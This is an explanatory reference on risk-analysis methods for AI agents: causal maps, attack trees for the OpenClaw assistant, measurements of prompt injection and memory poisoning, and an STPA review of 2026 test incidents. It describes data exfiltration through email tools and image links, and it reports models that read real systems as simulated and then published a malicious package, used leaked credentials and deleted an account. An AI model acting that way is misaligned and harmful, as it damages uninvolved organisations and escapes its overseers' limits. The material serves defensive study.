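A loop that returns 80% of the shock multiplies it by five. Six loops that each return 5%, and share only one statement, return 30% in total and multiply the shock by about 1.4. Potency would score the six loops six times higher than the single loop, even though they amplify the shock less. It also doesn't account for time, though a loop that takes a month to complete would hardly matter in a five-day outage.

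Potency's most serious weakness is that it can miss the cause of the whole crisis. The statement that Norway would have no alternative to Telenor's network scores zero because it is in none of the seven loops, yet an independent second network could prevent most of the harm. Strategyfinder does mark this statement as one of the busiest on the map. An analyst who wants to prevent a crisis should therefore start with the busy statements and the starting points, and use potency to find what would make the crisis worse once it has begun.

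Nobody has checked the Norwegian map against a real outage. Gonzalez and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, strategy mapping is the only approach that has demonstrably produced strategies against systemic risk that are usable and have been used, but Gonzalez is an author of all six works they cite in support. They state that none of them owns the software or works for the company that does, but the paper recommends the method to national agencies, and Paulsen had already persuaded his municipality to adopt it. The pandemic paper calls its results a proof of concept. It also notes that the workshops proposed some measures that authorities had already taken, and treats this as confirmation that the measures work, although it shows only that the experts and the authorities agreed.

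A separate team, Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), reached more cautious conclusions in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, 'watchpoints', and interventions*. They asked 36 experts to map threats to health in the UK from air pollution, disease and food insecurity. The experts used different software and produced 39 "risk cascades", most of them linear, partly because the team had asked for chains of events that end in harm. Participants preferred topical risks, such as labour shortages, and largely neglected others, including cyberattacks that exploit AI in the food system. The team also warns that its method mostly left out risks that compound one another, and that no such exercise can be complete.

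Different people's maps are also hard to compare. *How analyzing mental maps fail* applied several common techniques to the work of 30 graduate students who had analysed the same environmental problem, and got inconsistent results. The maps are still a good way to find out what people believe and where they disagree, and they give investigators specific arrows to test, but the scores they produce are much less trustworthy.

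### Chin's pathways for six catastrophic risks

Chin applies causal diagrams directly to six AI risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control, in which one very capable AI system takes over; gradual loss of control, in which many AI systems weaken society; environmental harm from data centres; and war resulting from an international race to develop AI. He first describes each risk along seven dimensions, then draws a flowchart from hazard to harm.

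This table shows the dimensions for two of the six.

| Dimension | What it records | Cyber offence | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | "Variable" in the text, "competent" in the summary |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both | Variable | Variable |
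| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting | Single agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those directly involved | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or an effect of an earlier one | First-order | "Variable" in the text, "first-order" in the summary |

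The dimensions help with choosing general measures. For intentional misuse, Chin suggests that developers check who their customers are. For multi-agent risks, he suggests mapping how agents interact, and for non-linear risks, he suggests methods such as STPA. But some of the labels are hard to defend. He codes cyber offence as "internalised", although the consequences he lists include damage to critical infrastructure and international conflict, which would affect many people who had no part in the attack. Chin acknowledges that his choice of dimensions is subjective.

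His pathway for cyber offence begins when a developer builds and deploys a model that is good at hacking. A malicious person then uses it to attack targets in several areas, disrupting infrastructure or supply chains. The diagram suggests where to intervene. Developers can limit the model's abilities, possible targets can strengthen their defences, and governments can prepare to contain the damage. The pathway is a helpful outline, but it has only about as much detail as the first and last rows of a full threat model. It doesn't show how the attacker gets access to the model, or what has to be true of a power company for the attack to succeed.

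Gradual loss of control is the only one of the six that Chin codes as multi-agent, so it is the best place to look for interaction between agents. The pathway has five steps:

1. Developers create AI systems that can do many kinds of work.
2. Companies and other organisations use them widely.
3. The systems displace people from jobs that pay.
4. People can no longer afford what they need to survive.
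5. Humans lose their autonomy.

Chin thinks little can be done at the first step, because people want capable AI for its benefits. Most of the safeguards come later, in how society adopts the technology and whether it provides for people who lose their income.

No step here involves one AI system affecting another. Many systems take part, but only in aggregate, as labour that becomes cheaper than people. The pathway he describes also runs in one direction, despite the label "non-linear". For cyber offence he does the reverse, citing an experiment in which teams of AI agents exploited previously unknown software flaws but coding the risk as single-agent. This coding is defensible if polarity records only whether the cause of the harm can be traced to one agent. But it leaves out how the members of such a team divide the work and whether stopping one would stop the attack.

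As in the Norwegian map, one extra arrow could create a loop. People who lose their jobs might spend less, so companies would lose sales and cut costs by replacing more staff with AI, which would reinforce the pathway. But unemployment might also push wages down until some companies hire people again, which would make the loop a balancing one. Both arrows are plausible, and they lead to opposite forecasts. A map can show both, but economists would need data on wages and hiring to settle the disagreement.

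Some of the other pathways are too vague to act on. For geopolitical risk, the event between the hazard and the war "could be triggered by any event". For sudden loss of control, Chin relies on a work of fiction. He notes that people who worry about this risk tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios because they focus on preventing or aligning a superintelligent system. He presents each pathway as only one possible scenario.

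### A map of review overload

Causal mapping may be more useful within a single company, where staff can check the arrows against records. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

A retailer uses agents to answer customers, change orders and issue refunds, and employees review each action before it takes effect. In a workshop, a reviewer says that she spends less time on each action when the queue is long. A colleague adds that he misses more mistakes when he hurries. The customer service manager explains that when a mistake gets through, she asks an agent to put it right. None of them has described a loop, but their statements form one:

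more agent output → less review per action → more accepted errors → more repair work for agents → more agent output

The loop reinforces itself. A shortcut also runs from "more agent output" to "more accepted errors", because more actions contain more errors even if the reviewers are as careful as before. This shortcut forms a second, smaller loop that doesn't pass through review time. The mapper should keep the shortcut because it represents a different argument.

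Some arithmetic shows how the loops behave. Let *W* be the number of new actions per day, and *N* the total including repairs. Agents get one action in ten wrong. The company has 1,800 minutes of review time per day, which gives each action three minutes if *N* is 600. At that pace reviewers miss 20% of errors, and the share they miss doubles whenever their time per action halves. It is therefore *N*/3,000, up to a limit of 100%. Each accepted error takes five further actions to repair. The number of repairs per day is 5 × *N*/10 × *N*/3,000, or *N*²/6,000, and the workload settles where:

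*N* = *W* + *N*²/6,000

With 600 new actions per day, the total settles at about 676, of which 76 are repairs. With 1,200, it settles at about 1,658, of which 458 are repairs, so doubling the new work increases repairs sixfold. At 1,500 new actions, repairs equal new work, and the reviewers miss every error. A manager who judged the agents by their performance at 600 would not expect this, because the agents themselves have not become worse.

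The company could break or weaken the main loop at any of its four arrows. The results below assume 1,200 new actions per day.

| Arrow | Measure | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output → less review per action | Add reviewers so that every action still gets three minutes | 133 repairs per day instead of 458 | Needs 4,000 minutes of review per day, more than twice as much as before |
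| Less review → more accepted errors | Add automatic checks that catch half of all errors before review | 152 repairs per day | Weakens the arrow without breaking it, and works only for errors that software can recognise |
| More accepted errors → more repair work for agents | Have staff make the repairs | No repairs by agents, and 240 repair tasks per day for staff | Creates a new loop if reviewers have to do this work |
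| More repair work → more output in the same queue | Give repairs their own queue and reviewers | New work gets 1.5 minutes per action instead of 1.1 | Repairs still need careful review |

The new loop in the third row would be easy to overlook. If the reviewers also make the repairs, they have less time for review, so they accept more errors and have more to repair. Undoing wrong actions automatically would avoid this, but a company can't always undo a refund once the customer has spent it.

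Potency, the number of loops a factor belongs to, is a poor guide here. Review time would rank last because it belongs to only one loop, while output, accepted errors and repair work each belong to both. Yet keeping review at three minutes per action eliminates 325 of the 458 daily repairs. With a map this small, estimating the strength of each arrow takes an afternoon and is much more informative than counting loops.

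The retailer may also have a balancing loop. When customers complain about errors, managers may give the agents less work, which gives reviewers more time. Whether this helps depends on how fast it happens. If complaints take three weeks to reach anyone who can reduce the workload, the extra repairs will have been filling the queue for most of that time. Oliver and colleagues use the term "watchpoints" for data that would show that a cascade is under way. The retailer's watchpoints could be the median review time per action and the share of agents' work that corrects earlier work by agents, both of which would change before the complaints arrived.

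Some arrows have better evidence than others. Microsoft's red team wore down human reviewers with repeated requests, which supports the link between volume and careless approval. The link from accepted errors to more work for agents is an assumption about how this retailer operates, and a week of task logs would be enough to test it. Microsoft's tests also suggest that an attacker could exploit the loop by sending the retailer thousands of trivial order changes. This could shorten the review of every other action, including a fraudulent refund, without hidden instructions in any of the messages.

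## An attack tree for a personal assistant that uses tools

An attack tree, unlike a causal map, starts from one harm and breaks it down into the things an attacker would have to achieve to cause it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier described the method in 1999. The tree's branches meet at AND gates, where the attacker needs every branch, or at OR gates, where any one branch is enough. A thief who wants a painting has to enter the museum AND get the painting off the wall, but can enter through a door OR a window. Bolting the painting to the wall works however the thief gets in, but locking the door achieves little while the window is open.

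*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer. OpenClaw takes instructions through messaging apps, runs shell commands (typed commands to the operating system), edits files, browses the web and keeps a memory between sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 220,000 installations in early 2026, and describes attacks on a live copy.

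### How outside text becomes a tool call

Most attacks on an assistant like this begin with prompt injection. In a single agent, the chain has three links:

1. The agent reads text that an outsider wrote, such as an email, a web page or a file.
2. The model takes part of that text as an instruction.
3. The software around the model turns its output into a tool call, which runs with the permissions that the user gave the agent.

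The second link exists because a language model receives everything in one stream. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) explains that the developer's rules, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool output may all share the same context. The third link makes the agent a confused deputy, because the agent can query the user's database and the outsider can't.

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, draws such chains as a causal graph. Each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and the condition it needs, and the graph marks where a defence could block the attack. In one example, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. The project's description includes an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program, and the assistant does so through its shell. Checking commands before they run could stop this even if the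 model tried to follow the instruction.

Developers would prefer to break the second link, since a model that never obeyed outside text would need few other safeguards, but they can't yet do so reliably. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a joint evaluation by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences. The paper also cites a "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems, and can change things in the outside world. OpenClaw has all three by design, and so does the travel-booking agent described earlier, which reads strangers' mail, holds a card and makes payments.

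### The tree for stolen customer records

Van hamme and colleagues model a realistic but hypothetical deployment in which a developer runs an online booking platform alone. OpenClaw answers his customers' emails, and he gives it other tasks over Telegram, a messaging app. It can query the live database, which also serves the website, the payment system and the reports. OpenClaw's sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running commands, is off by default.

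The analysts began by listing seven assets and asking how badly the business would suffer if each one leaked, was altered or became unavailable. They identified nine harmful outcomes and rated eight as high impact. They then kept only the threat sources with a plausible motive and a way in (a malicious customer, a competitor and an opportunistic outsider), and added accidents.

In the tree that the paper works through most fully, a malicious customer steals other customers' personal data.

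| Level | What it contains here | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Customers' personal data and booking records leave the company | Both objectives (AND) |
| Objectives | Redirect the agent; get the records out | Any one technique for each (OR) |
| Techniques | Prompt injection for the first; sending data with a tool, or hiding it in a link, for the second | Any one entry point or exit (OR) |
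| Entry points and exits | A support email with hidden instructions in its attachment; a network command, an outgoing email, or an image link in a Telegram reply | |

The analysts rate each entry point and exit as low, moderate or high in likelihood, based on whether the attacker has the skill to use it and whether it would work despite existing safeguards. An OR gate takes the highest rating below it, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. An AND gate takes the lowest, because the hardest objective holds up the attack. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, then:

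likelihood = min(easiest way to redirect the agent, easiest way to get the records out)

risk = likelihood × impact

With the default settings, both objectives score 3 and so does the impact, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum.

Turning on the sandbox and cutting off its network access stops shell commands from sending data out, but the risk stays at 9. OpenClaw's email tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the records to the attacker. It can also put them in the address of an image in its reply to the developer. Telegram fetches such images automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server without a click.

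To bring the risk down to 3, the developer also has to close these exits, with a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes data-carrying links from replies. The likelihood of injection stays high because the agent's job is to answer customers' emails. The defence is still possible because an AND gate joins the attacker's two objectives, so the developer needs to block only one of them.

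The score of 3 is probably too low. The paper notes that OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither added safeguard would stop the agent from visiting a web address that contains the data. Even with effective safeguards, the score can fall to 3 only if getting the data out takes at least moderate skill for this customer. If it is easy, the paper's lookup table still rates the route as moderate even when safeguards nearly always block it, so the score would stay at 6.

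The ratings for all three harms that the paper analyses in detail are:

| Harm | Source | Default risk | Change | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox, permitted recipients and link filter | 3 |
| Booking platform goes down | Competitor | 9 | Limits on the time, cost and number of database queries | 3 |
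| Booking records corrupted | Accident | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

In the second harm, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent follows the instruction and runs a query that pairs every booking with every other. With 100,000 bookings, this produces 10 billion pairs, and the website and payment system stall because they share the database. The sandbox doesn't prevent this either, because the agent needs the database to do its work.

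These numbers rank risks but don't measure them. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes to an objective, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%, but the OR rule rates the objective no higher than a single route. The AND rule overstates risk, because two independent steps are less likely to succeed together than either is alone. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes exist, and recommend also looking at the full set of routes. Looking at the full set shows that the sandbox does help, because it closes one route.

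Other attack-tree methods rely on similar judgements. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) calculates likelihood along the whole path and takes the impact from the attacker's goal at the root. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare study, gives prompt injection a likelihood of 4 on a scale where 3 means "possible", because the attacker needs only ordinary access and no clinical knowledge. That is a sensible rating of how easy an attempt would be, but it doesn't establish how often an attempt would change a patient's treatment.

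### The same tree without an attacker

The outcome in the last row, corrupted booking records, can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the revenue reports are wrong.

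MATRA handles this with almost the same tree. "Unexpected behaviour by the model" replaces "redirect the agent", and a general estimate of how often such errors occur replaces the attacker's skill. The AND gate remains, because a faulty command does no damage unless the agent can also execute it. Van hamme and colleagues rate the error as moderately likely and execution of the command as highly likely, so the overall likelihood is moderate and the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

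That 3 for impact is questionable because the method gives each harm its highest rating across all sources. The paper rates deliberate corruption of the database as high but accidental corruption as moderate. With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4 before the safeguard and 2 after it. A company comparing accidents with attacks should rate their impact separately, or it will overstate the risk from accidents.

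Read-only access would prevent this harm, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, as the developer wanted it to. The risk score doesn't include this loss of function. The paper's alternative is to have a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent, which keeps the agent useful but relies on the person to notice a missing condition. Either safeguard would also cover a case the tree leaves out, where the developer forgets to write "unpaid" and the agent does exactly as he asks.

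### What STRIDE catches and misses

An analyst using STRIDE, the checklist mentioned earlier, would have found most of these harms. Information disclosure covers the stolen records, denial of service covers the stalled database, and tampering covers altered bookings. The analyst would also ask whether a stranger could pose as the developer on Telegram (spoofing) and whether the logs show who ordered a refund (repudiation). Elevation of privilege covers a customer who gets to use the agent's database access.

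The checklist can also account for context. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to systems built on language models and gives each risk a severity score. The score for "token wasting", in which an attacker increases a system's usage, rose when the scenario no longer required the attacker to have high privileges.

STRIDE is much weaker at showing how one event leads to the next. In the theft of customer records, the email comes from a real customer, the agent is entitled to query the database, and the email tool sends a message as it should. An analyst who checks each component separately could approve all three. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) similarly argues that STRIDE and comparable methods can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. The paper promotes MAESTRO as the replacement, but a team can combine methods, using a checklist to find possible entry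 points and a tree to connect them to a harm, much as MATRA takes its techniques from published catalogues.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) revises the checklist instead. It keeps the six categories but gives them new meanings. Tampering, for example, covers poisoned training data. Its test sent 50 hostile prompts, three times each, to a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content. None of these outcomes involves a tool call, so the test stops before the third link of the chain.

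*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. The category includes prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. Like many of the catalogues, it mixes causes with their effects.

ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several image-reading AI models list threats from a diagram of the system, and another model reconciles their lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams. In one example, a model that had found only prompt injection before training also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use afterwards. The paper says the platform significantly improves accuracy, but it reports training losses and sample outputs, not how many threats the models correctly found, missed or invented. Bandara and colleagues see signs of overfitting, meaning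 the models may have learned the training diagrams too closely.

### Measuring what survives each stage

Experiments can replace some of the judgements in a tree. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested a research assistant made by Nvidia, where several of them work. The assistant searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a final report. The team, which included staff of the security company Lakera, designed 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, making 2,310 runs in total. They measured each attack's effect after the first summary, after refinement and in the final report.

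In eight scenarios, the attack came from the user, for example as a request for help making illegal drugs. In the other 14, it came from outside text. The team inserted this text directly into the search results, so they didn't have to craft a document that the search tool would find. This isolates the later links, but the results don't measure how often a planted document would reach the agent.

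The team scored each result from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success). The average score for attacks in outside text fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while the average for attacks by the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. A likely reason is that each stage rewrites the material to suit the user's request, so irrelevant instructions from a web page tend to drop out. When the user's request is itself harmful, each stage works towards it.

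The paper reports that refinement and finalising reduced the risk from outside text by 68% and 65%. These figures must be the shares that remained, because 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 gives the final score of about 0.17, while reductions of that size would have left only 0.04. The score was therefore about 0.26 after refinement, and about 45% of the original effect remained at the end.

One scenario tests an exit from the MATRA tree. Injected text told the assistant to include an image link in its report and to insert the user's email address and ID into web addresses, and in at least one run it did both. After the team instructed the final stage not to display unrelated links or phrases, the average score across four scenarios of this type fell by about half, but at least one attack still fully succeeded in each scenario. The average understates the danger because an attacker who can try repeatedly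 needs only one success.

The scores have other limits. An AI model graded most of the scenarios, and it agreed exactly with human graders on 76.8% of a sample of 99 reports. Partial successes count as 0.5, so an average of 0.17 isn't a success rate. The assistant follows a fixed sequence and its tools can only read, so no run could end in a payment or a deleted file. Ghosh and colleagues also left out accidents.

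Wang and colleagues measured the remaining step, from a corrupted agent to a harmful action. They connected OpenClaw to working accounts on Gmail and the payment processor Stripe, and tried to make it take actions such as leaking private data or issuing refunds. They first planted false information in the files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions, then sent a request in a later session that could trigger the harm. They counted an attack as successful only if outside evidence, such as a refund recorded by Stripe, showed that the agent had acted without asking for confirmation.

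Without planted information, the harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time on average across four AI models. False memories raised this to 74.4%. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 87.5% of the false memories, and it carried out the harmful action 60.0% of the time when the researchers made sure the false memory was in place.

Multiplying the two figures gives 52.5%, but the measured rate for the whole attack was 44.2%. The product was also too high for most other combinations of model and planted text. Perhaps the memories a model accepts most readily are less effective at causing harm, or the agent weakens them when it writes them in its own words. An analyst who measures each link separately should also test the full chain.

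An agent's weakest point can also change with the underlying model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that OpenClaw was weak at handling input and updating its stored state when it ran on GPT-5.4 mini, and weak at planning when it ran on Kimi-K2.5. If the model changes, an attack tree's ratings may therefore be wrong even if its branches still apply.

Some attacks skip a link in the causal chain. When Wang and colleagues gave OpenClaw a safety checklist to consult before acting, the success rate of attacks using false memories fell from 89.2% to 17.5% on the model they tested. Malicious add-ons still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because their code can run without the model reading it.

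### Memory loops and other agents

OpenClaw's memory forms a loop that an attack tree can't represent. The agent loads its stored files at the start of every session and rewrites them as it learns, so a false memory can influence what the agent records next. The arrows in an attack tree run only one way, from entry points to a single harm. Dehghantanha's causal graph also excludes loops. An analyst could draw a separate tree for each session, but would have to guess how many sessions the false memory lasts.

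Poisoned memory is the only one of MATRA's nine harms whose impact Van hamme and colleagues rate as moderate instead of high. That rating may be fair if poisoned memory leads to no further harm, but in Wang and colleagues' tests a false memory tripled the success rate of other attacks. The most direct fix is to tell the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its files. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the share of malicious changes the agent accepted fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes it accepted also fell, from 100% to about 6%, which leaves an assistant that hardly learns anything.

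MATRA also covers only one agent. Van hamme and colleagues say that systems of several agents may need extensions to show how an attack passes between them. *ATAG* (2025) traces attacks across connected agents by adapting an existing program that generates attack graphs, in which one step can contribute to several attacks. These graphs still start from an attacker, so they would not show two well-behaved agents overloading the same database.

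The OpenClaw trees may already be out of date. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the project's announcement of its August release, says the update changed every part of the software, including memory, plugins and security. The update contained about half of all code changes ever merged into OpenClaw. A new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. A developer reusing the tree for stolen records should first check which tools now run outside the sandbox, since the old rating of 9 depended on that.

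## The 2026 tests in which AI models entered real companies' systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were meant to run in closed environments against fictional targets. STPA suits these cases better than an attack tree, because it examines who controls a process and what they don't know about it. An attack tree fits poorly because nobody had set out to attack the organisations.

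### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Developers use these exercises before a release to measure how well a model can hack, so Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Irregular, a security-testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

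That first report, published on 30 July, covers three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September, adds a fourth and examines the first three in much more depth.

| Claude model | How it came to a real system | How its reasoning explained the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by mistake, couldn't end the task and searched elsewhere | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
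| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | It got online and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down and it searched neighbouring addresses | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

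The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The model reached the internet within about 30 actions and soon settled on publishing the package, which it expected the fictional company's systems to install. When it met PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real upload would not be acceptable. In the next step, it decided that the internet was probably simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and because the date was 2026. It then took more than a thousand actions to get an account.

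Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model's reasoning described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

The research model was more careful at first. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it wasn't. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it still downloaded their email addresses and deleted an account. The July report doesn't mention the deletion. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after it had cut off its target, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried to abandon the task seven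 more times. During the same run, it also took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time, although each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Only after this did Anthropic start checking its own transcripts, on 23 July. It stopped all cyber tests that day and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. This first search missed some transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. A wider scan of about 481 million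 transcripts found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's judgement changed between the two reports. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped without being told to. By September, it considered the models' behaviour misaligned in two ways. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

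The hopeful sign also turned out to be weak. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment at which it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within *n* stretches would be:

1 − 0.945ⁿ

This reaches about one half after 12 stretches, or 120 more actions against a real company. If a model that has argued itself into continuing tends to repeat the argument, the stretches are not independent and the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

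### The same environment with Meta's and Google's models

Meta confirmed a similar case in early August. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey of Reuters quote Meta as saying that its model exploited a security weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The news site The Information reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also altered the other company's internal systems.

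On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they took place in May, again in an Irregular exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation. Better monitoring of the runs would have shortened the delay before Irregular notified the developers, and a deadline for public reporting would have shortened the seven weeks that followed.

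Gemini reportedly stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but replays later made this look like luck. Google would have to run similar replays to show that Gemini stops more reliably than Anthropic's model.

According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular partly blames the incidents on skipping its usual check that a fictional target doesn't share a name with a real business. It also says that its instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint that the prompts set no limits, because the model was told where the target was but not that everything else was out of bounds.

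Irregular calls the internet access unintentional, and Anthropic says that neither side knew about it. Those accounts are harder to reconcile with what one of Sabin's sources told her, which was that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically run with internet access. Irregular also argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled access. A network check would fix a route left open by accident, but if each company had a different test in mind, they need a written agreement on what the test includes before anyone checks the network.

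### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA for complex systems such as aircraft. The method has five elements, shown here with the travel-booking agent from earlier:

1. **Losses** are outcomes that the people involved want to prevent. The customer loses a deposit.
2. **Hazards** are states of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the agent's power to pay an unverified account.
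3. **The control structure** is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and which feedback comes back. The customer instructs the agent, the agent instructs the payment service, and the service returns a receipt.
4. **Unsafe control actions** are commands that create a hazard. A controller may fail to give a command that is needed, give one that is unsafe in the circumstances, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it stop too soon or run too long.
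5. **Loss scenarios** explain why a controller would do this. Often its picture of the process is wrong, because the feedback was missing, late or misleading. The agent pays because it took the hotel agent's summary as confirmation.

Leveson calls the controller's picture its "process model". It doesn't have to be a conscious belief. A thermostat's process model is the temperature its sensor reports, and if a broken sensor reads too low, the thermostat will overheat the room even though the rest of it works correctly. This makes STPA convenient for AI models, because an analyst can ask what information an AI model's action depended on without first settling whether the model believes anything.

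STPA can also handle loops, since commands and feedback form one. It identifies ways control can fail, but it doesn't assign them probabilities or rank them by likelihood.

### Turning losses into rules for tool calls

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues about the change. The email reveals the reason, even though each tool worked correctly.

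The analysis starts with the people affected. For each, the developer lists what that person values and turns it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. Colleagues value timely notice, so a late message is a loss too. The developer then looks for agent behaviour that could cause each loss and writes a requirement against it. Since a language model may or may not follow a requirement written in ordinary words, Doshi and colleagues translate the requirements into two rules that software can check:

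- An email must not contain data that is private to people other than its recipient, or anything derived from such data.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call before it runs. It could allow the call, block it, require another call to follow it, or ask the user. It would need labels stating what each tool can do, whether each piece of data is confidential, and whether the data's origin is trustworthy.

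The team tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analysis program searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the safeguards were left out, but found none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people with the safeguards in place. This is a stronger result than a test on sample conversations, but it applies to a simplified description of an agent. The program that would enforce the rules on a working agent was planned but not yet built.

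The two rules also conflict if a developer applies them literally. The meeting moves because of the private appointment, so its new time derives from private data. The first rule would then block the email that the second requires. The paper resolves this by letting the user approve the disclosure, but that brings back some of the confirmations its approach is meant to avoid.

Doshi and colleagues leave the control structure out of their version of STPA, so they don't analyze why a controller would give an unsafe command. This hardly matters for a calendar agent, because the rule blocks the email regardless of why the agent tries to send it. Analyzing the break-ins requires the full method, because several controllers were wrong at the same time.

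### An STPA analysis of the break-ins

The analysis below is this reference's, not Anthropic's or Irregular's. The main loss is that an organisation outside the test has its systems entered or its data exposed. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack, with no safeguards against hacking, can reach machines whose owners did not agree to take part.

| Controller | What it controlled | Its wrong picture | Missing feedback |
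|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test team | The prompt, the safeguards, and the start and end of each run | The environment has no internet access | A connection test before the run and live monitoring during it |
| Irregular | The network and the fictional companies' names | Models can't get online, and no real company has this name | A check of the name, and alerts on outgoing traffic |
| The AI model | Commands sent to other machines | Every machine it can reach belongs to the exercise | A list of permitted targets, and a working way to report a broken task |
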